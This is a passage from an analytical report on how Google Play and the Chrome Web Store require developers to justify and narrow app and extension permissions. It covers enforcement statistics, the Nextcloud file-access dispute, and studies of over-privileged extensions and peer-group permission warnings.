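The new rule covers only apps built for Android 17 or later because the contact picker, unlike the photo picker, does not work on older versions of Android. A developer could delay complying by continuing to build for Android 16, but not indefinitely, because Google stops offering outdated apps to new users with up-to-date phones. It had done this to about 1.5 million apps by the time of its 2023 security report.

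#### Precise location

The location button is roughly the location equivalent of the contact picker. A user who wants the nearest cash machine taps the button, and the app receives the phone's precise position until that session ends. Google's *Minimum Scope* requires apps built for Android 17 or later to use the button for one-off tasks such as tagging a photo, filling in a delivery address or sending a friend one's current position. The developer adds a manifest flag that restricts precise location to the button.

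With the button in place, Google has four levels of location access. The table matches each to a feature, using Google's own examples.

| Feature | Narrowest access that works | What the developer must justify |
|---|---|---|
| Regional weather | Approximate location | Nothing wider |
| Finding a nearby cash machine | Precise location for one session, through the button | Nothing wider |
| Turn-by-turn directions | Continuing precise location while the app is in use | Why neither approximate location nor the button is enough |
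| Alert when a child leaves an area | Background location | Why the feature fails without background access, with a video |

This ladder lets a reviewer ask how much location access an app needs, which is more useful than asking whether it needs location at all. A weather app, for example, needs location but works just as well if the reading is three streets off. The button isn't available to apps built for older versions of Android, but their developers must still use approximate location where it is enough.

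Two features of the same app may need different levels of location access. For instance, a bank's branch finder can use approximate location to show the three closest branches, but need precise location to guide the customer to the door. The developer can combine the two lower levels without asking for continuing access. This is better than having the original request approved or refused, and is possible only because Android now offers intermediate options.

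#### Local networks and editing contacts

On 25 August 2027 Google will begin requiring declarations for two more permissions. The local-network permission, new in Android 17, lets an app find and connect to devices on the same home network, such as smart lights and televisions. Malicious apps could use the set of devices in a home to help identify and track its owner. A device picker is the narrower alternative. The other permission lets an app manage contacts, and Google will limit it to apps with core functionality that system pickers cannot support.

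A declaration may matter more for local network access than for most permissions, because some users will never see a prompt for it. Google's *Verhaltensänderungen*, a guide to behaviour changes in Android 17, explains that the new permission belongs to the existing group for nearby devices. This group has the same weakness that Akanji and colleagues described in other groups. Users who have already approved another permission in the group won't be asked about the new access, so only the store's reviewer will be.

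### AI in review and warnings before submission

Google said in 2020 that people would review every background-location submission. In 2025 it added its latest generative AI models to app review, which it says help human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. Finding such patterns is different from judging whether a developer's reason is good enough, and Google has not said that it uses the models to analyze declarations or make that judgment. It also has not published how often the models' findings are wrong.

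Google has also moved some checks earlier. Play Policy Insights, a feature of the program most developers use to write Android apps, shows comments on their code as they type. Google started with functions that access private data such as location and photos. A developer who adds a photo permission might learn straight away that it requires a declaration, while switching to the photo picker is still easy. After the developer uploads the finished app to Play Console, Google's website for publishers, further checks look for common causes of rejection, including misused permissions and broken links to privacy policies. Manuel announced that the Play Console checks would flag likely problems with contacts and location from 27 October 2026.

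Early warnings could prevent some of the late rejections that most frustrated the developers Tahaei and colleagues interviewed. They suit mistakes that a program can recognise, such as a missing form or a `READ_CONTACTS` line in an app that only sends invitations. But developers who want the data for reasons other than the one they give also see these warnings, and can reword a request until the warning disappears, so someone still has to judge the reason.

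### Why the yearly counts rose and fell

Google reported that it kept 1.3 million apps from getting too much access in 2024 and over 255,000 in 2025, a fall of about 80%. For 2023, it reported that it had "rejected or remediated" almost 200,000 app submissions to ensure proper use of sensitive permissions, such as background location and SMS.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against excessive access | Almost 200,000 submissions | 1.3 million apps | Over 255,000 apps |
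| Policy-violating apps kept off Google Play | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | Over 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | Over 80,000 |

The 2023 figure is not comparable with the others, because one app can account for several submissions and "sensitive permissions" may be a narrower category than the "sensitive user data" of the later reports. Comparing the figures directly would suggest that over-requesting rose more than sixfold in 2024 and then fell sharply.

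Even the two later figures are hard to interpret. In its report *Google*, the German news site heise online took the fall as a sign that developers were following privacy rules more closely. Google gave a similar explanation for the overall drop in policy-violating apps, saying that identity checks and other barriers had discouraged bad actors and that its new tools had helped honest developers comply.

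Deterrence probably explains some of the fall, but not most of it. The number of banned accounts roughly halved in 2025 and the number of policy-violating apps fell by about a quarter, so there may well have been fewer bad actors. But the count for excessive access fell much further than either. Most surplus permissions seem to come from libraries, copied code and habit, and deterrence cannot influence developers who do not know that their apps request too much.

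Earlier warnings fit this pattern better. They reach careless developers as well as dishonest ones, and Google aimed them at permissions first, which could explain why this count fell fastest. If the warnings worked, many developers removed a permission before submitting their apps, and the lower count would be good news. Google has not published how many developers saw a warning or what they did next, so this remains a plausible guess.

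The timing of new rules may also have affected the count. In September 2024, Google began asking every developer with photo and video permissions to justify or remove them. If Google counted the apps that removed them that autumn, the 2024 figure would include a large one-time batch. If it counted apps only when it blocked an update, most of that batch would fall in 2025, and the drop would be even harder to explain. The contacts and location policies offer a rough test, because if new rules drive the count, it should jump again in 2027.

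Google could also have changed what it counts, as it has at least once before. According to a footnote in the 2023 report, Google Play had begun to calculate policy violations from the messages it sent to developers, to match European reporting rules. That change came too early to explain the fall between 2024 and 2025. Google may also have treated apps affected by changes to libraries differently from year to year. In 2023 it got the makers of 31 libraries to limit their use of sensitive data, which affected more than 790,000 apps, and it reported those apps separately from the 200,000 submissions. Including a group of that size in one year's total and leaving it out of the next would account for about three-quarters of the fall.

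The least flattering possibility is that Google caught less. Some dangerous apps did get through in 2025, including 77 reported by heise online that contained software for stealing from bank accounts and had 19 million installations in total. This shows that Google's review missed some apps, but not that it missed more than the year before. Liao and Xing's finding that nearly a fifth of very popular apps request permissions they don't use is a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that over-requesting is still common. However, their study covers a single period, and many of the permissions they flagged don't require a declaration.

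Early warnings and the end of the first wave of photo removals seem the most likely explanation, but nobody outside Google can check. It would help to know how many apps requested each restricted permission each year, how many forms Google received, and how many it refused. A fall in requests would suggest that developers were behaving better, but if only refusals fell, Google's review had probably become laxer.

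### Nextcloud loses access to files

The counts are also accurate only if Google was right each time it decided that access was excessive. Nextcloud's Android app could be one of the 1.3 million apps in the 2024 total. Google refused it a permission in September 2024 and restored the permission in May 2025.

Nextcloud is a German company whose software lets people and organisations store files on a server they control instead of using a service such as Google Drive. Its Android app had around 800,000 users, according to heise online's *Nextcloud developers*. The app used All files access to automatically upload new files of any type from folders the user chose.

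In September 2024 Google rejected a Nextcloud update and told the company to remove the permission or use "a more privacy aware replacement", naming the Storage Access Framework and the MediaStore API. Nextcloud appealed several times but said it received only copied answers and links to documentation. It had bug fixes to release, so it gave up the permission, and Google accepted the update. The full version stayed available on F-Droid.

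tobiasKaminsky (2025), in *GPLAY*, a public notice on the project's issue tracker, explained the consequences on 14 January. Automatic upload now worked only for photos and videos. The app also needed an additional location permission to upload photos with their place information intact. So the narrower alternative removed one broad permission and added a smaller one.

After the change, some users reported gaps in their backups. One said that two phones had stopped uploading after 17 December 2024 and that, even after the user granted the new permission, the app ignored photos taken in between. People who rely on automatic backup tend not to check it, so they could have lost a phone before noticing that their photos were missing from the server.

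#### Would the alternatives have worked?

Nextcloud made the dispute public in May 2025. It correctly argued that the MediaStore API could not replace the permission because it handles only media files. It also said that the reviewer had misunderstood how the app worked, and that it could not use the Storage Access Framework because that system exists to share Nextcloud's files with other apps.

In the issue thread, other developers quickly challenged the second claim. According to Android's documentation, which one of them quoted, an app can use the framework to reach every file in a folder the user selects, including its subfolders. Another, a self-described Android developer, said the framework could "definitely" serve as a workaround. A user had also noticed that the storage app Mega synchronised other kinds of file while showing only the photo and video permission, which hinted that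 a workaround was possible in practice.

Andy Scherzinger, Nextcloud's head of development, then conceded that the company could rebuild some of the functions this way, though the experience would be somewhat worse for users. But the framework does not let an app select a whole memory card, the Download folder or other apps' private data, all three of which some Nextcloud users backed up.

Nextcloud's public statement also exaggerated the loss by referring to "file uploads" when the app had lost only automatic uploads. People could still upload any file by hand, as a user pointed out in Nextcloud's forum.

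Google was probably wrong to refuse Nextcloud the permission, though the refusal harmed users less than Nextcloud's statement implied. Google's published rule accepts file managers, as well as backup apps that need automatic access to several folders. Scherzinger described Nextcloud as a file and document manager. If that is its core functionality, the app qualified, and being unable to back up the Download folder was a substantial loss. A reviewer could also have seen Nextcloud as an app for viewing files on a server, with automatic upload as an extra. The forum user recalled that automatic upload began as a camera backup and gained other file types only later. Google's wording leaves room for both views, but it allows an exception where the alternatives do serious damage, and they did here.

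Google contacted Nextcloud on the morning of 15 May 2025 and offered to restore the permission. Nextcloud prepared a test version for that evening and hoped to release the finished update early the following week. Google had rejected appeals for eight months but reversed its decision within days of the public complaint. heise online's *Google gives in* reported that it was unclear why Google had withdrawn the permission or why it was restoring it. Google did not answer the editors' questions, and its side is known mainly from the messages Nextcloud described, which cited security and the more private alternatives.

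#### Judging a competitor's app

Nextcloud accused Google of using the review to damage a competitor. Google sells cloud storage and also decides which storage apps can read an Android user's files. Nextcloud said that Google's own apps and those of several other large companies kept the permission it had lost. It suspected that Google would not dare treat Microsoft or Apple this way because they could retaliate.

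There is little direct evidence of such a motive. Scherzinger listed Box, which also competes with Google in cloud storage, among the companies that still had the permission. If Google wanted to hold back rivals, it is odd that it let Box keep the permission, unless Nextcloud is right that being large protects a company. The forum user added that, to their knowledge, Google Drive's app had never offered automatic upload of arbitrary files, so Google was not reserving that feature for itself. A reviewer who misread the app and an appeals team that repeated the first answer would explain the events just as well.

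Google's closest thing to a reply is a general promise from 2020, when it introduced the background-location rule. Vitaldevara wrote that Google would judge all apps by the same factors, "including apps made by Google". Vitaldevara was writing about location, and Google has published no results that would let outsiders check the promise for location or files.

The objection holds even if Google acts in good faith. Google loses little when it wrongly refuses a competitor, and may even gain customers, so it has less reason to find and correct such mistakes quickly. An appeal to someone outside the company would help more than another assurance of fairness. Nextcloud considered no such appeal practical, because it thought a lawsuit would be too expensive and a complaint to the European Union too slow for an app that needed to release updates in the meantime.

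## The Chrome Web Store's minimum-permission policy

The Chrome Web Store requires developers to give a written reason for every permission an extension declares, while Google Play, also run by Google, requires one only for certain restricted permissions. Since October 2019, extension developers have also had to choose the narrowest permission that supports each feature.

### What an extension can reach

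Extensions run in the browser, where people read email, do their banking and look up medical symptoms. An extension's manifest can list permissions to use particular browser functions, such as managing bookmarks or downloads, and host permissions, which specify the websites on which the extension may act. A host permission can cover a single site or, with the pattern `<all_urls>`, every site the user visits.

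A host permission lets an extension insert code into the pages of the sites the permission covers. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, an extension also needs one to monitor network traffic or to read cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* warns that an extension with this access to every site can collect a person's browsing history, copy data from banking pages and steal passwords.

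Some honest extensions, such as ad blockers, need access to every site the user visits. But many extensions act only when the user clicks on them, and these can use the narrower `activeTab` permission, which gives temporary access to the current page. Developers can also make a permission optional, so that Chrome asks for it while the extension is running instead of at installation. Google's *User controls for host permissions* describes settings that let users restrict an extension to chosen sites, or to pages where they click on it.

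### From advice to a rule

Smith announced the minimum-permission policy on 30 May 2019, in the update on Project Strobe. The store then had more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users actively used at least one. Google had always encouraged developers to request little access. The new policy required them to use the permission that exposed the least data when several could support a feature.

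On 23 July 2019 Google published the policy text and said that from 15 October it would remove or reject extensions that broke it. Developers had four and a half months from the first announcement to comply. Google suggested that they review their permissions, switch to narrower ones where possible, and publish their reasons for requesting them in the store listing or on a page inside the extension.

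The current rule, in Google's *Program Policies*, requires developers to request "the narrowest permissions necessary" for their features. If more than one permission would work, they must choose the one with the least access to "data or functionality", so the rule covers powers such as changing the browser's settings as well as access to data. Developers may not "future proof" an extension by requesting a permission for a feature they have not yet built.

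The ban on future-proofing matters because developers can lose users when they add some permissions later. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that requested one more permission. Chrome disabled the extension until each user approved the change, and 50,000 users left within days, compared with about 700 on an ordinary day. Maddock thought most of them had probably stopped using the extension long before. Even so, such losses give developers a reason to request every permission they might need in the first version.

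Maddock's case also shows that requiring the narrowest permission does not help much when that permission is still broad. The extension only needed to open pop-up windows from its companion website, but the permission that allowed this also covered settings for the camera, microphone and location. Maddock eventually made the permission optional, so the extension would ask for it only when a user needed the feature.

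Unlike the SMS rule, Chrome's policy has no list of accepted and refused uses. A reviewer must compare each permission with the alternatives for the same feature, so the result depends on which features the developer chooses to offer. Google limits that choice by requiring every extension to have a single purpose that is "narrow and easy to understand". For example, an extension that converts images cannot also compile bibliographies.

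A separate rule governs what developers do with user data. Walton (2026), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, announced that from 1 August 2026 any user data an extension collects must be strictly necessary to its disclosed purpose. The announcement did not change the permission rule, and an extension can satisfy one rule but not the other. An ad blocker, for example, may need to read every page without needing to keep a record of those pages.

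### The developer's form

Developers explain their permissions on a form in the store's dashboard. Google's *Fill out the privacy fields* describes its main parts:

- **Single purpose:** The developer describes what the extension is for.
- **Permissions:** The form lists the permissions in the manifest, and the developer writes a reason for each one. Google tells developers who find a permission they don't need to remove it and upload a new version before continuing.
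- **Remote code:** The developer declares whether the extension runs code that is not in the submitted package and, if it does, why this is necessary.
- **Data use:** The developer ticks the types of data the extension collects and certifies that its use complies with Google's rules.

The question about remote code helps keep the form's other answers reliable. If an extension downloads code from a server, a reviewer cannot examine that code, and the developer can change it after approval. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* explains that Manifest V3, Chrome's current manifest format, bans remote code altogether.

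The developer must also link to a privacy policy. Google may remove an extension, even after approving it, if the developer's answers on the form contradict that policy or the extension's behaviour.

#### A weak reason and a strong one

Suppose a translation extension requests access to every site, and its developer justifies the request by writing, "Required to translate websites and give users the best experience." The developer of an extension that needed much less access could also truthfully write this.

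A stronger justification might read: "The extension automatically translates pages in languages the user has selected. It must check the language of each page as it opens, before any click, so `activeTab` is not enough. It sends a page's text to our server only if the page is in one of those languages." The table shows how a reviewer could test this invented answer.

| Question | Weak reason | Strong reason | What the reviewer could check |
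|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature needs the access? | Translation in general | Automatic translation | Whether the listing promotes the feature, and whether it works without a click |
| Why every site? | No answer | A page in a selected language could be anywhere | Whether the code checks the language of each page |
| Why not `activeTab`? | No answer | It works only after a click | Google's documentation of `activeTab` |
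| Where does the text go? | No answer | To the developer's server, for selected languages only | Network traffic while opening pages in other languages |

If the reviewer finds that the extension translates a page only after a click, the request fails however well the developer words it. *Apples and Oranges* (2015), a study of software that requests too much access, uses a similar example. A menu that appears when the user clicks could serve many people equally well with far less access, even though translation seems to require putting code into web pages. According to the study, finding such a design can take considerable effort and a deep knowledge of Chrome, so a weak reason may come from an honest developer who doesn't know about the alternative.

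A strong reason for requesting a permission does not prove that the developer has good intentions. A developer who wants to read every page a user visits could add automatic translation to justify the access. The reviewer could confirm that the feature works and that text leaves the browser only when it should, but could not confirm what happens to the text on the developer's server.

### Most extensions declared permissions they did not use

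In December 2019, two months after enforcement began, Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues downloaded most of the Chrome Web Store to check whether extensions used the permissions they declared. Their paper, *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (2022), compared manifests with code, much as the Android studies of unused permissions had done. To learn which browser functions each permission unlocked, they generated test extensions with different combinations of permissions and recorded which functions ran. They counted a real extension as over-privileged if any declared permission had no matching function in its code, and as compliant otherwise.

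The paper reports the share of its 136,018 browser extensions that complied as 37.8% in the introduction, 39.8% in the abstract and 40.8% (55,548 extensions) in the detailed results. Only the last figure matches the paper's counts, so the other two may be left over from earlier drafts. The paper also gives a compliance rate of 48.3% for everything the researchers downloaded, including 17,566 Chrome apps and 17,343 themes. Themes only change how the browser looks and almost never declare permissions, so 99.9% of them complied, which raised the average.

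About three in five browser extensions declared at least one permission that their code did not appear to use. Of the 18,991 extensions with the `cookies` permission, 12,174 did not use it. The same was true of 10,667 of the 15,602 with `webRequest`, which lets an extension observe network traffic. An unused permission can become dangerous later, because an update can start using it without Chrome alerting the user.

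The most common unnecessary permission was `tabs`, which 56,463 extensions requested without needing it. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suspect that its name confuses developers. An extension can open and rearrange tabs without it, and needs it only to read details such as a tab's address or title. Requesting it by mistake can put users off, because it triggers the warning "Read your browsing history", according to Google's *Permissions*.

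The study probably counts some extensions as over-privileged when they are not, because its program could not follow heavily disguised code, remote code or code that an extension assembles while running. Up to 24% of the browser extensions declared that they might assemble code while running. The researchers therefore call the flagged extensions "potentially" over-privileged.

The analysis also misses much of what the policy is meant to prevent. The researchers automatically counted an extension as compliant if it declared only host permissions, so a simple calculator with access to every website would pass. The program also could not detect permissions that the code uses but the extension does not need. The 40.8% figure is therefore the share of extensions without an obvious surplus permission, rather than the share that met Google's rule.

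When the researchers repeated the analysis six months later, they found little change. Eight of the ten most common surplus permissions had become 4% to 16% rarer. This may be an early effect of the rule, or the second download may have contained fewer extensions. Surplus `activeTab` permissions rose by 8%, perhaps because some developers added the narrower permission without removing the broader one that made it redundant.

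#### No matching earlier count

Earlier studies cannot show whether the policy made a difference. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues cite work by Felt and colleagues that found 14.7% of 1,000 extensions over-privileged. *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (Rana and Nagda, 2014) reported that almost half of 9,558 popular extensions requested more permissions than they used. In chronological order, these figures and the 59% from 2019 would suggest that over-requesting kept growing and that the rule did nothing to stop it.

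The studies used different methods, though. Rana and Nagda searched only background scripts and ignored surplus permissions that they considered harmless. They chose extensions by popularity, while Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues took nearly everything they could download. The December 2019 count also came too early to show the rule's effect, since many developers would not yet have updated their extensions.

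No study isolates the policy's effect. To isolate it, researchers would have to run the same tool on manifests from before and after October 2019, preferably for the same extensions. They would also have to separate the policy's effect from that of other changes, such as Manifest V3, which Google released in November 2020. Google has not published a Chrome counterpart to its 98% figure for text messages and call logs.

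### What a review at submission can reach

Google reviews each new version of an extension before it appears in the store, using automated systems and people. It has to check that every permission is necessary. It also re-examines published extensions periodically. Developers usually get 7 to 30 days to correct a minor violation. For serious violations, Google removes the extension immediately, and if it finds malware, it also disables the extension in users' browsers.

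Without the later checks, the rule would miss a large part of the store. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that in February 2023, 59.5% of the store's 124,094 extensions had never been updated. More than 40,000 had not been updated in over four years, so their current versions dated from before Google announced the minimum-permission rule. Only a later check could have caught an unnecessary permission in those versions.

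The neglected extensions affect fewer people than their number suggests. Those that had never received an update averaged 1,974 users, compared with 30,708 for the others. Researchers could also use them as a rough baseline for the policy by comparing their manifests with those of newer extensions, although abandoned extensions probably differ from maintained ones in other ways.

Hsu and colleagues found that extensions containing malware remained in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. This is a minimum, since some may have been harmful before that update. One was last updated in December 2013 and stayed for another eight and a half years. Google had accepted that version long before the minimum-permission policy existed, so its survival reflects the later checks more than review at submission.

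Broad access is also a poor sign that an extension is malicious. Access to all sites was among the most common host permissions for extensions with no known problems, but not for extensions with malware. Reviewers who focus on the broadest requests will therefore spend much of their time questioning honest developers.

Reviewers could learn more by comparing similar extensions, but they appear to do so rarely. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions with the same background code. Google removed three for policy violations, weeks apart, and left the other six. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, identified 17,021 published extensions that probably broke some store policy, and 86% of these were identical or extremely similar to ones Google had already taken down.

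Of the extensions that Moreno and colleagues collected between March 2020 and March 2024, 52% had left the store by the end of that period, and Google had taken down 79% of those. The takedowns cover every kind of violation, including spam and extensions with almost no content, so they don't show how well Google enforces the permission rule.

More recent evidence shows that malicious extensions still pass review. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, screened 5,551 AI-themed extensions released between January and mid-September 2025. They found that 154 of them, nearly 3%, were malicious and had not been reported before. The true share may be higher, because their method could have missed some.

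Attackers have also taken over extensions that people trusted. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) cites two recent attacks of this kind, one affecting at least 3.2 million users and the other 2.6 million. The original developer of a hijacked extension may have given honest reasons for each permission. The minimum-permission rule can still help, because an attacker who takes over an extension gets only the access it already has. Surplus permissions are therefore worth removing even when the developer means no harm.

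In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (August 2026) wrote that reviews had taken longer because submissions had increased significantly over the past months. Google limited each developer to two published extensions by default and introduced automatic installation tests before submission. Bay reported that review times had returned to normal, but did not say whether reviewers now spend less time on each permission.

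### Developers dispute the findings

The rule has led some developers to give up broad access. Pushbullet's *Let's Guess What Google Requires In 14 Days* (2020) describes how the makers of the extension, which shares links and notifications between devices, responded to a warning from Google. They made what they called a "small sacrifice" so they could drop a powerful permission. The new version requested access only to Pushbullet's website and the user's own computer, along with `activeTab` and a few browser functions.

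Google rejected Pushbullet's revised extension about a day later, giving the same reason as before. Pushbullet asked what else it needed to change and had received no reply when it published its account. Another permission may well have been unnecessary, but the developers could only guess which one. The guessing was avoidable, since a reviewer who has identified an unnecessary permission can name it.

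Later notices did name the permission, but developers sometimes disputed the finding. One developer, writing as lgug2z, had maintained an extension for three years when Google sent an automated email saying that the extension requested the `cookies` permission without using it. The developer appealed, explaining that the extension relied on a login cookie when contacting the developer's own website, but Google upheld the finding. The developer then added a call that only read the cookie and printed it to a log, and the extension passed.

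Judging by the code the developer published, Google was probably right that the extension did not need the cookie permission. According to Google, an extension needs this permission when it reads or changes cookies through Chrome's cookie functions. The published code instead sent ordinary web requests, to which the browser can attach a login cookie by itself. But the check produced a worse result than leaving the extension alone would have, because the extension kept the permission and began reading the user's login cookie to prove that it used the permission.

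This is a basic weakness of testing for unused permissions. A program can easily check whether the code calls a function, but a developer can pass the test by adding a call. A reviewer who read the written reason and asked what would stop working without the permission would have been harder to satisfy, and could have explained the misunderstanding.

In other cases, Google seems to have been wrong. Rob H received a similar notice about an extension for Reddit and, in *Rejected for "not using" the cookies permission* (2021), pointed to the place where its code used Chrome's cookie functions. Google resolved the problem within hours of an appeal. In August 2025, a developer posting as Incarnae reported that Google had rejected an extension for not using the `storage` permission, although the code used it in several places. These are developers' own accounts, and developers who had no trouble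 rarely post, so the accounts can't show how often Google makes such mistakes.

Rob H also raised a harder question about narrower alternatives. The extension could have worked without the `cookies` permission if part of it had run on a server, but the developer would have had to pay for the server while giving the extension away. Google's policy doesn't specify how much a developer must spend to avoid a permission. Using a server could also have sent more of the user's data elsewhere, so requesting fewer permissions would not necessarily have made the extension more private.

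Since January 2025, Google has let developers appeal each violation only once. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Soares, 2025) presents this limit as a way to make appeals more efficient. Reviewers no longer have to consider the same argument repeatedly, but a developer who submits a careless appeal can't try again. Even a developer who is sure that a permission is necessary may find it quicker to add a pointless line of code than to appeal.

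### Reasons that users do not see

When users install an extension, Chrome shows them its standard warnings but not the reasons the developer wrote for the reviewer. Maddock wanted Chrome to show those reasons too. People who saw a request to change their camera and microphone settings could not tell that the extension needed the permission only to open pop-ups. Developers can explain their requests in the store listing, as Google suggested in 2019, but users may not see that explanation when an update asks for more access.

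Google publishes some of what developers declare. Chrome Unboxed reported that extension pages would begin showing what data each extension collects, based on information from its developer. Users can see, for instance, that an extension collects browsing history, but not why it needs access to every site.

Maddock acknowledged that developers could "stretch the truth" in reasons shown to users. This risk is serious because the research that Wang and colleagues cited found people more willing to grant a permission when they saw a reason for it. But the reasons on Chrome's form should already have been reviewed, which makes them safer to publish than unchecked explanations. Outside researchers could also compare the published reasons with the code and report any false ones.

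## Google's experiment with warning developers instead of refusing them

In August 2017, more than a year before it announced the SMS rule, Google began telling some Android developers that almost no similar app asked for a permission they had requested. Developers could keep the permission without writing a justification, and Google did not hold back their apps. Peddinti and colleagues reported on the first 19 months.

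Comparing apps can reveal unnecessary permissions as well as unused ones. At the launch, Pelikan, Hogben and Erlingsson (2017) gave the example of colouring book apps in *Identifying Intrusive Mobile Apps Using Peer Group Analysis*. Most of these apps work without the user's precise location, so one that asks for it stands out.

Google staff had helped develop the idea in *Apples and Oranges*, which borrowed it from business economics, where analysts judge a company against others in its industry. The study addressed careless developers and explicitly excluded those who set out to steal data.

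### Finding an app's peers

Google Play's own categories are too broad for this comparison. Its travel category, for example, includes both navigation apps, which need the user's location, and hotel-booking apps, which can manage without it. Browsing data has a different weakness: people who look at a game may go on to click on a discussion forum about it, and nobody has clicked on a brand-new app at all. Google therefore combined browsing data with the apps' own descriptions:

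1. **Collect the data.** Google takes each app's name, category and description, translated into English if necessary. It adds the ten apps most closely related to it in users' browsing, if there are any.
2. **Turn each app into a vector.** A machine-learning method called word2vec represents every app and every word as a list of 200 numbers. Training gives similar numbers to items that often appear together. Chess and draughts apps end up close to each other because words such as "board" and "piece" appear in both kinds of description.
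3. **Measure the distances.** The cosine distance between vectors *a* and *b* is 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Gmail's nearest neighbour was another email app, at 0.41. A messaging app was at 0.68 and a chess app at 0.85.
4. **Select the peers.** Google keeps the nearest 150 to 200 apps, leaving out any with too few installations.
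5. **Count the permissions.** Google warns the developer if fewer than 1% of the peers request a permission that the app requests. In September 2018 it raised this threshold to 3%.

At the 1% threshold, Google sent a warning only if no more than one peer requested the permission. At 3%, the limit was four or five peers, depending on the size of the group. Google started with a very low threshold because it expected developers to ignore warnings that were often wrong.

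To test the peer groups, Google asked 17 employees to rate how similar pairs of apps were, without telling them which method had matched each pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new method's pairs averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 for an older method that used only descriptions. Matching by browsing data alone did nearly as well as the new method, at 0.79, but left about one app in ten without a match. In a second test, which included some more distant peers, the new method scored 0.82 and matching by browsing data scored 0.66.

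Even the second test used only each app's 30 closest peers, while the warnings depended on up to 200. The ratings therefore do not show whether the other 120 to 170 apps in a group were similar enough for a fair comparison.

### A warning with a commercial threat

The warning appeared in the pre-launch report, a set of automatic test results that developers could see before publishing an app. It included the name of the permission, the percentage threshold, and the number of similar apps that had stopped requesting it. It also suggested looking for an alternative or explaining the permission to users. Developers who ignored the warning saw it again with the next version if the permission was still unusual.

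The warning also said that "requesting unnecessary permissions can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". The threat was plausible because Pelikan and colleagues had written that peer comparisons helped Google decide which apps to promote and which to examine more closely. A developer who kept an unusual permission had reason to worry about losing downloads. The study therefore can't show how many developers would have responded to the comparison alone.

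### Most removals were not the ones Google suggested

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned developers about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. Developers later removed at least one permission from 11,289 (59%) of these apps, but they removed only 5,725 (20%) of the permissions they had been warned about.

Peddinti and colleagues overstate the response when they conclude that 59% of warned apps "adhered to our warnings", because the 59% includes apps that removed only permissions Google had not mentioned. Even if each of the 5,725 removals of a permission named in a warning came from a different app, at most 30% of the warned apps removed one. So at least about half of the apps that removed something kept every permission they had been warned about.

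Developers' responses varied widely by permission. Among apps warned about the camera permission, only 7% dropped it, compared with 65% of those warned about access to the phone's list of accounts. A camera permission usually supports a feature that the developer knows about, even if it looks odd to outsiders. *Apples and Oranges* quotes a user who complained that a banking app could take pictures, not realising that it photographed cheques for deposit. Account access is less visible and easier to leave in by accident. Some of the permissions in the study were also obsolete in newer versions of Android, which would have made them easy to give up.

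Developers of the warned apps also removed 45,866 permissions that Google had not warned them about. For instance, Google sent only 29 warnings about reading stored files, but developers removed that permission from 1,374 of the apps. These removals did not clear a warning, which stayed until the developer removed the permission it named. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that a warning about one permission led developers to reconsider the others.

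Some developers may also have checked their other apps. Of the 15,645 developers who received a warning, 3,758 removed 60,993 permissions from apps that had received no warning. The study doesn't include an estimate of how many permissions these apps would normally have lost over the same period, so it is unclear how many of the removals resulted from the warnings.

### How much of the change came from the warning?

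Developers remove permissions for many reasons, such as a change to a library or a feature they no longer offer. Peddinti and colleagues therefore compared the warned apps with two other groups. The apps in the first group had similarly unusual permissions, but their developers did not receive the pre-launch report and so never saw a warning. Google had found nothing unusual in the apps in the second group.

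| | Warned apps | Unusual apps without a warning | Ordinary apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of apps | 19,215 | About 12,000 | Over 1 million |
| Removed at least one permission | 59% | 45% | 9% |
| Average permissions removed per app | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The unusual apps are the better comparison, because they had the same kind of permission to remove. The study reports that the warning increased removals by "an additional 31%". This is the relative increase from 45% to 59%, a difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the warning caused about 14 in every 100 warned apps, or roughly 2,700, to remove something when they would have removed nothing without it. About three-quarters of the warned apps that removed a permission would have done so anyway.

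The warned apps removed 51,591 permissions in total. Had they removed permissions at the same rate as the unusual apps that got no warning, the total would have been about 32,700, so the warning would account for about 19,000 of the removals.

The study's largest number, 55 billion app installations affected, is not adjusted for apps that would have removed permissions without a warning. It is the total installations of every warned app that removed any permission, assuming that all users updated to the new version, and it counts a person once for each app they installed. Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020) gave developers the 55 billion figure and the "nearly 60%" of warned apps that had removed permissions, but not the 45% of similar apps that had done so without a warning.

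#### The groups were not random

Even the 14-point difference may not be entirely due to the warning, because Google did not choose at random which developers would see it. Developers who received the report may have tested and updated their apps more often than the others. An app can drop a permission only in an update, so frequent updates would lead to more removals even if every developer ignored the warning. The three groups had similar proportions of popular and unpopular apps, but the study does not compare how often developers updated them.

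The report also contained other test results, such as performance problems. A developer might have removed some permissions while rewriting part of an app to fix one of these problems. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole report, including the warning, against no report.

The bias could also make the warning seem less effective than it was. If developers who used the report were more careful, they might already have removed the permissions they didn't need, leaving fewer to remove after a warning. Statistical tests showed that the differences between the groups were very unlikely to be due to chance, but such tests cannot show whether the groups differed from the start.

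The timing of the removals doesn't show whether the warnings caused them. Half of the removals of warned permissions came within three months, and a quarter came in the next version, but about 30% took ten or more versions. Peddinti and colleagues point out that some developers may have already prepared several releases, but the warning is a less convincing explanation after that many versions. Google's SMS rule also began to affect developers during the last months of the study.

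Google could have measured the effect much more reliably by showing the warning to a random half of the developers whose apps qualified. Apart from the warning, the two halves would then have differed only by chance. Peddinti and colleagues suggest controlled experiments for future work, but mainly to compare different versions of the warning.

### When the warning was wrong

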